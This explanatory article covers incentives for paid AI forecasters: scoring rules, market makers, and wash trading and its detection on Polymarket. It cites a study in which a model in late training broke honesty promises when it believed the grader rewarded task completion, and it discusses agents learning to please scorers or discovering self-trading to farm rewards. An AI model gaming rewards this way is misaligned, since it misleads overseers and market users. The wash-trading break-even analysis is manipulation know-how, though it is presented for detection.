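# Telling sincere belief from reward farming when AI agents are paid for forecasts

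## How payment for a forecast can reward something other than belief

A probability forecast gives the likelihood of an event as a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7 for a cut in interest rates by March. Governments, firms and traders have long paid people for such forecasts, and software agents built on language models now supply them too. These agents trade in prediction markets, enter forecasting tournaments and answer requests for a fee. During training, they also receive reward for forecasting events whose outcomes the trainer already knows. The buyer wants the agent's opinion but observes only a number or a trade and, later, the outcome. Payment has to depend on what the buyer can observe, and an agent can sometimes produce that without having an opinion.

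An agent's belief is the probability it reaches from its evidence and would act on if nothing else depended on its report. Often something else does depend on the report. In *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014) give the example of a vaccine maker that sells more doses when the forecast for flu is high. The report is the probability the agent states, or the one its trade implies. Reward farming is activity that collects a payment and would be the same whatever the agent believed about the event. For example, an agent is farming if it answers 0.5 to every question to collect a participation fee, or if it buys contracts from itself to climb a ranking by trading volume.

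### Proper scoring rules

The classical way to pay for a belief is to wait for the outcome and apply a formula called a scoring rule. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the probability of an event is p maximizes their expected score by reporting p, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952.

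Most payments for forecasts use one of two formulas. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let r be the report.

- Brier score: (r − x)², a penalty, so lower is better.
- Logarithmic score: ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it does not, so higher is better.

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes one line of algebra. A forecaster with belief p expects the penalty

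p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not involve r. The first is zero when r = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the only best one. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), which rises until r reaches p and then falls. Some sensible-looking formulas don't reward honesty. If the sponsor pays 1 minus the absolute difference between r and x, a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1.

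The logarithmic score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily than the Brier score. If a forecaster reports a probability of 0.001 for an event that then happens, the Brier penalty is 0.998, close to its maximum of 1. The logarithmic penalty is 6.9, and it has no maximum. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use both rules as training rewards for a language model and limit its reported probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the logarithmic penalty at 6.9.

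### What the money buys

Suppose a sponsor pays $10 × (1 − (r − x)²) for a forecast of an event that everyone puts at even odds, where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent that does no research reports 0.5 and gets $7.50 whatever happens. A second agent does research, which is equally likely to move its belief to 0.7 or to 0.3. If it ends at 0.7 and reports that, it gets $9.10 if the event happens and $5.10 if it does not, so it expects 0.7 × $9.10 + 0.3 × $5.10 = $7.90. If it ends at 0.3 and reports that, it also expects $7.90.

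Research therefore earns 40 cents. In general, the gain under this rule is 10 dollars times the average squared distance that the evidence moves the belief, here 0.2² = 0.04. If the research costs 50 cents in computing and data, the diligent agent nets 7.40 dollars, less than it would have made without the research. Neither agent has lied, since the idle one does believe 0.5, but the payment may not have bought any information. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) both point out that any proper rule elicits a belief once the agent has formed it, but that proper rules differ in how well they reward the agent for forming one.

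How much they differ depends on how much the sponsor can pay. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) looks for the payment rule that gives the strongest incentive to make an effort while keeping payments within bounds. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, explain that for an agent that cares only about its average pay, the best rule makes the graph of expected pay against belief a V with its point at the starting odds. For an even-odds event and a ceiling of 10 dollars, the sponsor pays the full 10 if the agent gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5, and nothing otherwise.

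| Payment rule | Uninformed agent expects | Agent at 0.7 or 0.3 expects | Gain from research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × (1 − squared error) | 7.50 | 7.90 | 0.40 |
| 20 × (1 − squared error) | 15.00 | 15.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 for the right side of 0.5, else 0 | 5.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |

The third rule is cheaper than the first and makes the 50-cent research well worth doing. However, reports of 0.51 and 0.99 earn the same, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper, and the sponsor can count on learning only which outcome the agent thinks is more likely.

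Risk aversion can also lead an analyst to misreport a belief. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes an event has a probability of 0.75 and is paid under the squared-error rule, with a top payment of 100. An honest report pays 93.75 if the event happens and 43.75 if it doesn't, an average of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will report 0.5, the same number the sponsor would receive from an agent with no knowledge.

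### Prediction markets and the logarithmic market scoring rule

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens, and nobody has to state a probability. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to profit by buying at 60 cents, and such purchases push the price up. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes the theory that, under standard assumptions, the price combines participants' separate beliefs into one running probability estimate.

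In a market with few traders, a trader may have nobody to trade against. Hanson's (2007) *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* solves this by turning a scoring rule into an automatic counterparty. Anyone may replace the current report by paying its score and receiving the score of the new one. A trader who moves the probability of the eventual outcome from r to r′ earns b(ln r′ − ln r), where b is a constant that the sponsor chooses. Leaving the report alone earns zero, whereas repeating the even odds that everyone already accepted earned 7.50 in the squared-error scheme above.

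In its usual form the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, sells shares. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the number of shares outstanding on each of n outcomes. *LOPMM* (2026), a study of market makers for combined bets, gives the cost function and the prices:

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)), price of outcome i = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A trade that changes the outstanding shares from q to q′ costs C(q′) − C(q). With b = 100 dollars, two outcomes and an opening price of 0.5, an agent that believes the event has a probability of 0.7 buys about 84.7 "yes" shares for 51.08 dollars, which brings the price to 0.7. It gains 33.65 dollars if the event happens and loses the 51.08 dollars if it does not, so it expects a profit of 8.23 dollars.

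Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so only the first and last prices affect the sponsor's bill, however many people trade in between. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) gives the sponsor's maximum loss as b ln n if the market opens with equal prices, which here is 69.31 dollars.

The same property makes empty trading unprofitable. Revenue depends on the final number of shares, not on the sequence of trades, so an agent that buys its 84.7 shares and sells them straight back pays 51.08 dollars, gets the same amount back and earns nothing. If the platform adds a bonus of 1 percent of the money traded, the round trip earns 1.02 dollars, whatever the agent believes about the event. A hundred round trips a day earn 102 dollars, which is more than the most the sponsor could lose on the forecast itself. The scheme works only if trading fees are below the bonus and nobody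 else trades between the purchase and the sale, but an automated agent can usually place the two trades close together.

### Accuracy payments and activity payments

The bonus is an activity payment, which depends on volume, orders, requests or participation, whatever the outcome. An accuracy payment depends on how the report compares with the outcome. A payment's label is not enough to tell which kind it is. The squared-error scheme includes both kinds, although it looks like pure accuracy pay. It equals a flat 7.50 dollars plus 10 × (0.25 − (r − x)²), so anyone who reports 0.5 receives 7.50 dollars whatever the outcome.

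Payments for activity have a legitimate purpose, since new markets need traders and new networks need users, but rewards for activity have also been linked to fake trading. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) cites estimates that fake trades made up 25 to 70 percent of volume on unregulated crypto token exchanges, and lists the inducements there: volume thresholds for listing, places in public rankings, and rebates tied to volume. It warns against applying these estimates to prediction markets, where the inducements differ.

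Such fake trades are called wash trades. They take place between accounts that are under common control or in collusion, and they add volume without changing anyone's real position. Regulated exchanges define them partly by purpose. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions (“FAQ”) Related to Rule 534 (“Wash Trades Prohibited”)* (2020), guidance from an operator of futures exchanges, refers to trades entered "without the intent to take a bona fide market position". Researchers who have only a ledger cannot see intent, so they have to infer it from trading patterns. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026), a study of the crypto-based market Polymarket, excludes purchases by wallets that did a large share of their trading with a small number of other wallets, which it treats as a sign of possible wash trading. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) notes that wash trades can also move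 the price, so someone reading the price may mistake noise for new information.

Many of these schemes rely on Sybil accounts, a computer security term for accounts that one party runs and presents as separate participants. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Blockchains are roughly in this situation, since anyone can open another wallet at almost no cost. Sybil accounts can also corrupt pay for accuracy. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) describe a forecaster who uses puppet accounts to enter bad forecasts on questions she has answered, so that her score improves relative to the crowd.

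An airdrop is a free distribution of a new token to past users, often in proportion to their recorded activity. It effectively pays users for past activity, so expecting one is enough to make trading attractive just to build up a record. Splitting trades across many wallets gains nothing if the distribution is strictly proportional, but it earns more if there is a minimum payout per wallet or a cap on payouts to large ones.

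In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated a sponsor who funds a market on the release dates of datasets and employs a monitor to gather evidence. When the sponsor paid the monitor per report, it filed the same findings repeatedly, and the number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world. In six further worlds, Claude models read the news and traded on behalf of clients. When the sponsor paid the monitor for new evidence, clients of the stronger model made 12.5 units more profit per episode, in the simulation's own money, than clients of the weaker one. When the sponsor paid per report, the gap was 2.9 units, which was smaller than its margin of error. Six worlds is a small sample and no real market was involved, but the results are consistent with the idea that paying for volume can obscure the information that would have rewarded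 the better forecaster.

### What an agent believes, and who collects

All this assumes that software can have beliefs. One philosophical tradition sets a modest requirement for belief. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies to language agents, believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets a stricter requirement: the network must contain a representation that meets tests of accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects and actual use.

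A modest notion of belief is probably enough for judging paid forecasts, and we can test it from outside the model. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney-disease screening and the hidden-role game Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief, a single hidden number per case should predict all its answers. For the most capable models, it predicted them well, and the stated probability alone had over 90 percent of the predictive power of the other answers combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher probability before acting when the choice was framed as a bet.

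Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether models' stated probabilities leave out information the models have. They asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the decision helps predict the true diagnosis after controlling for the stated probability, then the stated probability left out information the model had. They found such omissions, though only small ones in the strongest models. No real money depended on the answers in either study, so the results describe what models report when they have little to gain by reporting something else.

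Smolin and Wilder also found that a belief depends on the particular run of a model as much as on the model itself. In the two models they examined, about half the variation in stated probabilities for the same case came from the line of reasoning that the run happened to follow, so two copies of one agent can sincerely disagree.

An agent's operator is the person or firm that deploys it, writes its instructions, decides how many copies to run and keeps the proceeds. The operator may be farming rewards even when the agent's forecasts are sincere. For example, an operator whose agents are paid by the number of requests they make may run a sincere forecaster a thousand times a day on a question whose answer has not changed. The reverse also occurs, when an operator wants honest forecasts but the agent has learned in training to please whoever scores it.

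Sincerity also differs from usefulness. A report is sincere if it matches the agent's belief, and informative if it adds something to what the price or other people's reports already made public. An agent that looks up a market price of 0.62, finds no reason to differ and reports 0.62 is sincere but adds nothing. This is fairly common. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models given the market price in their prompt stayed close to it. An agent that believes 0.9 but reports 0.75 to play safe is insincere, yet its report may still improve a price of 0.6. A payment rule can fail to reward sincerity or fail to reward new information, and fixing one problem may not fix the other.

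### Two tests

The first test is to change the agent's evidence, by giving or withholding a relevant news item, while keeping its pay the same. The forecast should change if it rests on belief but, by definition, not if the agent is farming rewards. An agent that copies the crowd will change its forecast only when the crowd does, which observers can check without an experiment. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) made this check on agents that estimated economic statistics before their official release and could have looked up professional estimates on the web. The agents' revisions barely tracked those of the professionals, with a median absolute correlation of 0.11 and as many negative correlations as positive ones. This is evidence against simple copying, but it does not establish what the agents followed instead.

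The second test is to keep the evidence fixed, change the reward, and see whether the report changes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a model on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the automatic grader rewards. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87 percent of trials when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion, and in 9 percent when they described it as rewarding honesty. A forecaster could be tested the same way, by hinting that the grader rewards extreme probabilities and checking whether a forecast of 0.7 rises to 0.9.

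Strictly proper rules make the second test more precise, because a sincere agent that cares only about average pay should give the same report under the Brier score, the logarithmic score, or either one doubled. A change in the report still doesn't prove farming. Liu and Saona's cautious analyst would move towards 0.5 as the stakes rose. Higher stakes may also lead an agent to do more research and honestly change its mind, so the evidence has to stay fixed.

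Outsiders can seldom rerun a trader's agent with different news or different pay. But when a platform adds or removes a bonus, it changes the reward for all its users at once, and anyone with the trading record can look for accounts whose activity started when the bonus began and stopped when it ended.

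## What Polymarket's rewards paid for

Polymarket is a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. For most of its history, traders paid no fees, and many expected it to issue a token one day. A public blockchain records every trade, so researchers can see what people did to try to earn the token before it existed.

### How a trade works

Each question on Polymarket has "yes" shares and "no" shares, and each winning share pays $1. Traders buy them with USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. An order to buy or sell at a given price waits in a public list, the order book, until someone accepts it. The trader who placed the waiting order is the maker, and the one who accepts it is the taker.

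Many trades are resales, in which one trader sells shares to another. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exchange can also match two buyers. If one pays 60 cents for a yes share and the other pays 40 cents for a no share, their combined dollar backs one new share of each kind. Two sellers can later reverse this and divide the dollar between them. Matching two buyers increases open interest, the total value of shares in unresolved markets, while a resale leaves it unchanged. All of these trades count as volume.

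Volume can mean the number of shares traded or the money paid for them. The difference is large for unlikely outcomes, since a thousand shares at 0.2 cents cost two dollars. Polymarket's pages count shares but put a dollar sign before the number, so this trade appears as $1,000 of volume.

Polymarket also lets anyone convert a dollar into one yes share and one no share. This conversion has no counterparty and adds nothing to volume. A person who instead buys the two shares through two wallets of their own ends up with the same holdings, and the only difference is that the purchase adds to recorded volume.

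### Why empty volume was cheap

Polymarket did not verify its users' identities, so one person could open any number of wallets and trade among them. Its interface for automated trading let a program send both sides of a trade within seconds. As late as October 2025 it charged no trading fees, so traders paid only the small cost of using the blockchain.

Volume was also potentially valuable because traders expected an airdrop well before Polymarket confirmed one in October 2025. Visibility was a second motive. By default, the home page ranked markets by their volume over the previous 24 hours, so anyone who wanted to draw attention to a question could do so by trading on it.

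### The break-even condition

Suppose an operator trades V dollars' worth of shares between two of its own wallets. Let R be the reward it expects per dollar of volume and f the fee per dollar, after any rebates. The operator also faces the risk that an outsider gets in the way. It normally looks up the best prices in the order book and sends two matching orders at a price in between. If an outsider places an order in that gap first, one of the operator's orders trades with the outsider and the other goes unfilled. The operator then holds a real position that it did not want. Let q be the chance of such an interception and ℓ the average loss per dollar when it happens. The expected profit is

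V × (R − f − qℓ),

so a wash trade pays when **R > f + qℓ**. The operator needs no opinion about the event to work this out.

R is largely a guess. It is the chance that the platform issues a token, times the chance that the fake volume isn't excluded, times the value of the tokens per dollar traded. For example, if an operator puts both chances at one half and values the tokens at $1 per $1,000 of volume, R is 25 cents per $1,000.

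The cost of interceptions is easier to estimate. Sirolly and colleagues found 200 wallets with names beginning in "MAY" that traded almost exclusively with each other. Together they traded over 116 million shares and lost $57.86, or about 50 cents per million shares. Such groups typically lose money overall, which makes sense because the outsiders who intercept their orders choose when to trade and may know more. But with a loss this small, even a remote prospect of an airdrop could justify the effort.

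### Two patterns in the trading record

On November 16, 2024, eleven days after the US presidential election, people could still trade on whether the Republican candidate had won Pennsylvania by 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points. An account called MAY20 bought 7,291 yes shares at 1.7 cents, and MAY175 bought the matching no shares at 98.3 cents. MAY175 then traded its no shares back and forth with MAY176, making 90 trades in about half an hour. Outsiders made only two trades in that time.

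By a rough calculation, the 90 trades produced $645,000 of volume, and the three accounts needed about $14,500 between them to make the trades. Then an outsider bought yes shares at 1.8 cents, filling an order that MAY176 had apparently meant for MAY175. MAY176 was left with $7,160 worth of no shares that it had to sell to strangers. If it lost a cent per share selling them, the interception cost it $73. The three accounts' trades made up 57 percent of all the shares ever traded in that market.

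In the second pattern, wallets pass the same shares along a chain. On December 27, 2024, a wallet bought 95 "no" shares at 98.6 cents each in a market on whether the US would add more than 300,000 jobs that month. It sold them to a second wallet, which sold them to a third, and so on through 985 trades among 16 wallets. A day later the last holder sold the shares to outsiders at 98.1 cents. The group risked at most $94 on the jobs report, lost 48 cents on the shares, and generated about $92,000 of volume.

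Polymarket has since introduced fees, so we can ask what the same trades would cost now. In November 2026, Polymarket charged the taker

number of shares × rate × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price and the rate was 0.05 for elections and 0.01 for economic questions. Makers paid nothing. The table applies these rates to the 2024 trades, before any rebates.

| | MAY175 and MAY176 | Chain of 16 wallets |
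|---|---|---|
| Trades | 90 | 985 |
| Shares per trade | 7,291 | 95 |
| Volume in dollars | 645,000 | 92,000 |
| Loss to outsiders | $73 (assuming 1 cent a share) | $0.48 |
| Fees at November 2026 rates | $548 | $13.83 |
| Cost per $1,000 of volume without fees | $0.11 | $0.01 |
| Cost per $1,000 of volume with fees | $0.96 | $0.16 |

An operator who expects to earn 25 cents per $1,000 of volume would have profited from both patterns in 2024. With fees, the MAY trades would lose money, but the chain would still be profitable. Fees are low in both examples partly because the price was close to a dollar. The fee per dollar of volume is the rate times (1 − p), where p is the price, so on an election contract priced at 50 cents the fee is $25 per $1,000.

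Some wash trades look like successful forecasts. In May 2025 an account called Mazric bought 33,970 shares at 56 cents on one side of a baseball game between the Mets and the Yankees. Therzia, an account in the same group, took the other side, and both held their shares to the end. Mazric gained about $14,900 and Therzia lost the same amount. Someone who looked only at Mazric's record would see a well-judged bet, but the group had taken no net position on the game.

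### Warning signs in the totals

Outsiders suspected some of this early on. A week before the presidential election, Fortune (2024) reported on suspicious activity, and a Polymarket spokesperson replied that the platform's terms prohibit market manipulation. Several signs of odd activity are visible in simple totals, without any algorithm.

The number of new wallets began to surge in May 2024. Two months after the election, wallets that had started trading since election day outnumbered all the older ones. Open interest, the amount of money at stake, showed no matching rise, though it should have grown if these were new customers with opinions to back. Tens of thousands of the new accounts had names that combined a first name with a few random characters, such as "Veronica2nge". A large fraction had gained or lost less than a dollar in total.

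Many of them also traded mainly at prices below 1 cent or above 99 cents. At very low prices, an account can trade many shares for little money. In April 2025, an account called monasa sold 12,000 shares at 0.2 cents on an unlikely German coalition government and bought them back at 0.1 cents. It did this 280 times, with three new accounts each time, trading 6.7 million shares for roughly $10,000. In this market and a similar one, monasa had 1,811 such counterparties, whose profiles were all created within the same 18 minutes one December morning.

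Some signs have innocent explanations. Volume rose relative to open interest, but legitimate trading programs, which buy and sell all day, would have the same effect. An election may also attract newcomers who bet a few cents. It is harder to explain 1,811 accounts that were created within minutes of each other and all traded with the same partner. Sirolly and colleagues estimate that wash trading made up nearly a quarter of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025.

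Polymarket doesn't provide a clean test of whether the activity started when the reward did. The reward was a rumor for most of the period, and nobody can date when traders began to believe it.

### Payment for standing orders

Polymarket also pays for orders that nobody has accepted yet. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* sets out a formula that scores each waiting order by its size and by its distance from the midpoint, which is halfway between the best price to buy and the best price to sell. Let v be the largest distance that qualifies and s the order's own distance, both in cents. Each share in the order scores

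((v − s) / v)² × b,

where b is a multiplier for live games, taken as 1 here. The platform adds up the scores separately for the two sides of the market. Bids for yes and offers of no count toward Q₁, while offers of yes and bids for no count toward Q₂. The trader's score is then

Q = max(min(Q₁, Q₂), Q₁/3, Q₂/3)

if the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents. Outside that range it is simply the smaller of Q₁ and Q₂, so a one-sided trader earns nothing. The platform samples the order book once a minute at a random moment and computes each trader's share of the total score. At the end of the day it divides the market's reward pool according to these shares.

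In a market with a midpoint of 50 cents and a limit of 3 cents, a trader bids for 100 yes shares at 49 cents and offers 100 at 51. Each order is 1 cent from the midpoint, so each side scores (2/3)² × 100 = 44.4, and the trader's score is also 44.4. With only one order, the score would be 14.8. With both orders half a cent from the midpoint, it would be 69.4. If the other traders' scores total 400 all day and the pool is $100, the trader with 44.4 points earns about $10.

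A program can do all this without any belief about the event, by placing an order on either side of the midpoint and moving both when the midpoint moves. By the definition used so far, this is reward farming, because the orders would be the same whatever the program believed. But the orders can be useful in a way that the MAY trades were not. They let someone who knows something about the event trade at once, at close to the current price, and so move the price toward what they know.

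The program loses money on this service when it trades with better-informed people. Suppose news breaks that makes the event 70 percent likely, and a fast trader buys the 100 shares on offer at 51 cents. The program loses $19, almost two days of rewards. In effect, the platform's rewards pass through the program to the informed trader, much as the sponsor of an automated market maker subsidizes information. This works only if other traders have a real chance to accept the orders. The random sampling makes it hard to post orders only for the moment they are counted. For live sports, where the exchange delays incoming trades, orders earn nothing until they have been posted long enough for someone to accept them. However, a program can collect the reward with little risk, and little benefit to anyone, by quoting in a market where nobody has any information.

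The formula also gives traders a modest reason to use Sybil accounts. Suppose a trader has Q₁ = 200 and Q₂ = 100. In one account, this scores 100. If the trader moves the extra 100 of Q₁ to a second account, the first account still scores 100 and the second scores 33.3, for a total of 133.3.

The *Standing Order Incentive Program* of Polymarket US, the company's exchange for American customers, instead pays for standing orders that someone has accepted, in proportion to the money paid on them. This alone would reward people for trading with themselves, so the program limits what counts from any one partner to 10 percent of a participant's total. A trader who matched $10,000 entirely with one friend would get credit for only $1,000. Splitting the trades equally among eleven friends would keep each friend's share below the limit, so the rule depends on accounts being hard to obtain.

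The program also caps the reward at half of what the participant paid for the contracts. This protects the sponsor's budget but probably does little to deter wash trades, since a group that holds both sides gets its money back when the market resolves. Such a group also paid no net trading fee as of April 2026, because Polymarket US charged takers 0.10 percent and paid makers 0.10 percent under its *Trading Fee Schedule*.

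### The law on wash trading, and software

The US Commodity Exchange Act prohibits wash trading (7 U.S.C. §6c(a)(2)(A)(i)). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates derivatives, including prediction market contracts. Its definition of wash trading, which Sirolly and colleagues reproduce, covers trades made "to give the appearance that purchases and sales have been made" without taking market risk or changing the trader's position. Like CME Group's definition, it depends on the trader's purpose as well as the trades themselves.

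It is not obvious how to apply this to software. The case is easy when an operator tells an agent to trade between two wallets to increase volume, because the written instruction is direct evidence of purpose. It is harder when the operator tells the agent to earn as large an airdrop as possible and doesn't say how. If the agent discovers self-trading, the operator may never have intended it. An operator who read the logs and left the agent running would have more trouble denying intent.

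Sincere trades can also be mistaken for wash trades. Copies of the same model can sincerely disagree, so a firm that runs many of them may have one buying yes shares while another buys no shares. If their orders happen to meet, volume goes up and the firm's total position does not change, just as in a wash trade. But each order reflected that agent's own forecast, and nobody was trying to fake trading activity. The firm could avoid the problem by offsetting its agents' orders internally before sending any to the exchange.

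An operator or regulator with access to the agents can rerun them without the reward for volume to tell the two cases apart. Platforms can act on less evidence. Polymarket reserves the right in its *Taker Rebate Program* to withdraw rewards for wash trading, "self-matching" and other inauthentic trading, which seems to cover the accidental case too.

### Fees, rebates and trading after the result

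Polymarket introduced fees in stages. In January 2026 it charged them only on 15-minute crypto markets. According to Coinlive, it extended them to politics, finance and several other categories on March 30. Geopolitical markets were still free in November.

At the same time, Polymarket began to return part of its fees to traders according to volume. Under its published terms for May 2026, takers with the highest volume recovered 50 percent of their fees. Makers also receive a share. In Polymarket's example, a maker earns $15 when their orders generate $100 in fees. An operator with both rates could trade with itself and recover 65 percent of the fee, so a wash trade would cost less but would not be free.

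The one-time bonuses for reaching a new volume tier range from $10 to $25,000. Polymarket measures progress by "weighted volume", which is the money spent times (1 − p) times a weight for the category, where p is the price. The fee is also proportional to the money spent times (1 − p), so the fee per unit of weighted volume is the fee rate divided by the category weight, whatever the price.

For crypto markets the weight was 2.3 and, according to Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program*, the fee rate was 0.07 until November 20, 2026. Reaching the first tier, at 2,000 units, cost about $61 in fees for a $10 bonus, so nobody would do it for the bonus alone. The rate for most crypto markets then fell to 0.01. At the old weight, the first tier would now cost $8.70, less than the bonus. A platform that cuts its fees must also cut the weights or the bonuses, or it will pay people to trade with themselves.

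A year after Polymarket confirmed the airdrop, press coverage still described token rewards as a possibility. In October 2026, Wired reported on two election markets on Polymarket's offshore platform, in Ethiopia and Romania, with over $600 million in combined volume. The trading took place after the races were over, according to the title of Slashdot's summary, *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). Most of the trading was in contracts on long-shot candidates who did not win. Researchers identified $284 million in questionable trades on the Ethiopian election. In the Romanian market, they flagged 99.6 percent of volume in some periods as suspected wash trading.

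The report's explanation is that some accounts may have been inflating their activity to qualify for a future token, which it calls "activity farming". The break-even condition suggests why they would choose a finished race. Once everyone knows the result, prices barely move and few informed traders are around to intercept an order, so q and ℓ are both small. Fees are also low. At the 0.04 rate that applied to politics before November, a million shares at a tenth of a cent would incur about $40.

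The $600 million may include honest trades as well as wash trades, because after an election a holder may prefer 99 cents today to a dollar when the market formally resolves. The figure may also overstate the money involved. If it counts shares, as Polymarket's own volume figures do, 600 million shares at a tenth of a cent would have cost only $600,000.

Polymarket told Wired that in the Ethiopian case it "immediately flagged this activity, investigated, and blocked the accounts from trading". It did not explain why the trades had continued for months before it acted.

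## Finding wash trades in the trading network

In most wash-trading schemes, the wallets close their positions quickly, because money tied up in one trade can't pay for the next, and they do so by trading with each other. Sirolly and colleagues start from these two features because a search for pairs of wallets that pass shares back and forth would find the MAY accounts but miss the chain of 16 wallets, and an operator who learned of the search could switch patterns.

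Closing a position quickly is not suspicious by itself, because market makers do it all day, and positions that traders opened and later closed account for two-thirds of all the shares ever traded on Polymarket. But traders on an exchange, including market makers, normally can't choose who accepts their orders. A wash trader has to arrange to trade with its own wallets, and that arrangement is visible in the record of who traded with whom.

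### Scoring a wallet by its partners

Each wallet's initial score is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed if it falls by at least 99.5 percent from its peak. If a wallet trades 90,000 shares in markets where it closes a position and 10,000 in markets where it holds until the result, it starts at 0.9. Because the score depends on volume, a wash trader can't lower it much with a few small, ordinary bets elsewhere.

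A computer then updates all the scores together, again and again. A wallet's new score is half its starting score plus half the average score of its trading partners, weighted by how many shares it traded with each:

x ← ½(x⁰ + Bx).

Here x is the list of current scores, x⁰ is the list of starting scores, and B is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the fraction of wallet i's volume that it traded with wallet j.

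The scores always settle on the same values. Each row of B adds up to 1, so multiplying a list by B replaces each number with an average of numbers in the list. If e is the list of gaps between the current scores and the final ones, the gaps after the next round are ½Be. An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the largest gap at least halves in every round. On Polymarket's full record, the scores settled after 12 rounds.

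A small example shows what the averaging does. Two wash wallets always close their positions and trade only with each other. A market maker elsewhere in the network also always closes its positions, but its customers trade only with it and hold their shares until the result.

| Round | Each wash wallet | Market maker | Each customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
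| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Final | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

If m is the market maker's final score and c is the customers', then m = ½(1 + c) and c = ½m, which gives m = 2/3 and c = 1/3. The market maker and the wash wallets started with the same score, so their final scores differ only because they traded with different partners.

The formula also protects anyone who buys and holds. A wallet that never closes a position starts at 0, so its final score can't exceed 0.5, no matter who it trades with.

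### Choosing a threshold for each market

The method flags a trade as a likely wash trade if both wallets score at or above a threshold, which it picks separately for each market from the range 0.8 to 0.99. The market maker in the example scores 0.667, well below the lowest possible threshold.

The choice of threshold depends on spillover. Of the shares traded in a market with a suspected wash trader on at least one side, spillover is the fraction that had an unsuspected wallet on the other side. It is close to zero if the threshold has separated a closed group from everyone else. The method picks the threshold with the lowest spillover, treating differences below 0.1 percent as ties and choosing the lower threshold when there is a tie. If spillover is above 10 percent at every threshold, the method flags nothing in that market.

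In the Pennsylvania market where the MAY accounts traded, the chosen threshold was 0.915 and spillover was 2 percent. At a threshold of 0.998, MAY20 and MAY175 would still have been suspects, but their main partner, MAY176, would not. Nearly all the suspects' trading would then have been with a wallet outside the suspect group, raising spillover to 98 percent.

### What the method found

Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to every trade on Polymarket's order book from November 2022 to October 12, 2025. These 67.7 million trades, made by 1.33 million wallets, covered 29 billion shares and 15.5 billion dollars. The method flagged 24.2 percent of the shares. About 30 percent of wallets had at least one flagged trade, and 14 percent had more than half of their volume flagged.

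Flagged trading began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60 percent of weekly volume that December. Its share had fallen below 5 percent by May 2025 and stayed low through the summer, then climbed to about 20 percent in early October. Fewer than one market in ten had any flagged trading.

| Category | Share of all volume flagged | Highest week |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90%, week of October 21, 2024 |
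| Elections | 17% | 95%, week of March 24, 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60%, week of December 23, 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21%, week of October 6, 2025 |

These are percentages of shares, not of money, so the headline figure does not mean that a quarter of the money traded was fake. For example, traders exchanged 326.5 million shares in a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election, and the method flagged 98.5 percent of them. That market supplied nearly 5 percent of all the flagged shares on Polymarket, but all the trading in it came to only 2.6 million dollars.

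### Evidence from transfers, names and losses

Nobody has a list of proven wash trades on Polymarket, so the researchers checked these results against evidence the method did not use, the blockchain's record of money sent directly between wallets. On October 24 and 25, 2024, a wallet called fengchu sent about 5,000 dollars to each of six others within four hours. By following such transfers, the researchers found a network of 1,028 wallets, including the MAY accounts, that had traded 407 million dollars' worth of shares. In one week that October, the network accounted for 70 percent of the dollar volume in Polymarket's sports markets. The method had flagged 99.9 percent of the trading within the network.

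Other groups could be identified by their wallet names. One consists of about 43,000 wallets with random ten-letter names such as "vOWdcRhNQl". These wallets did 93 percent of their trading with each other, and the method flagged 91 percent of those internal trades.

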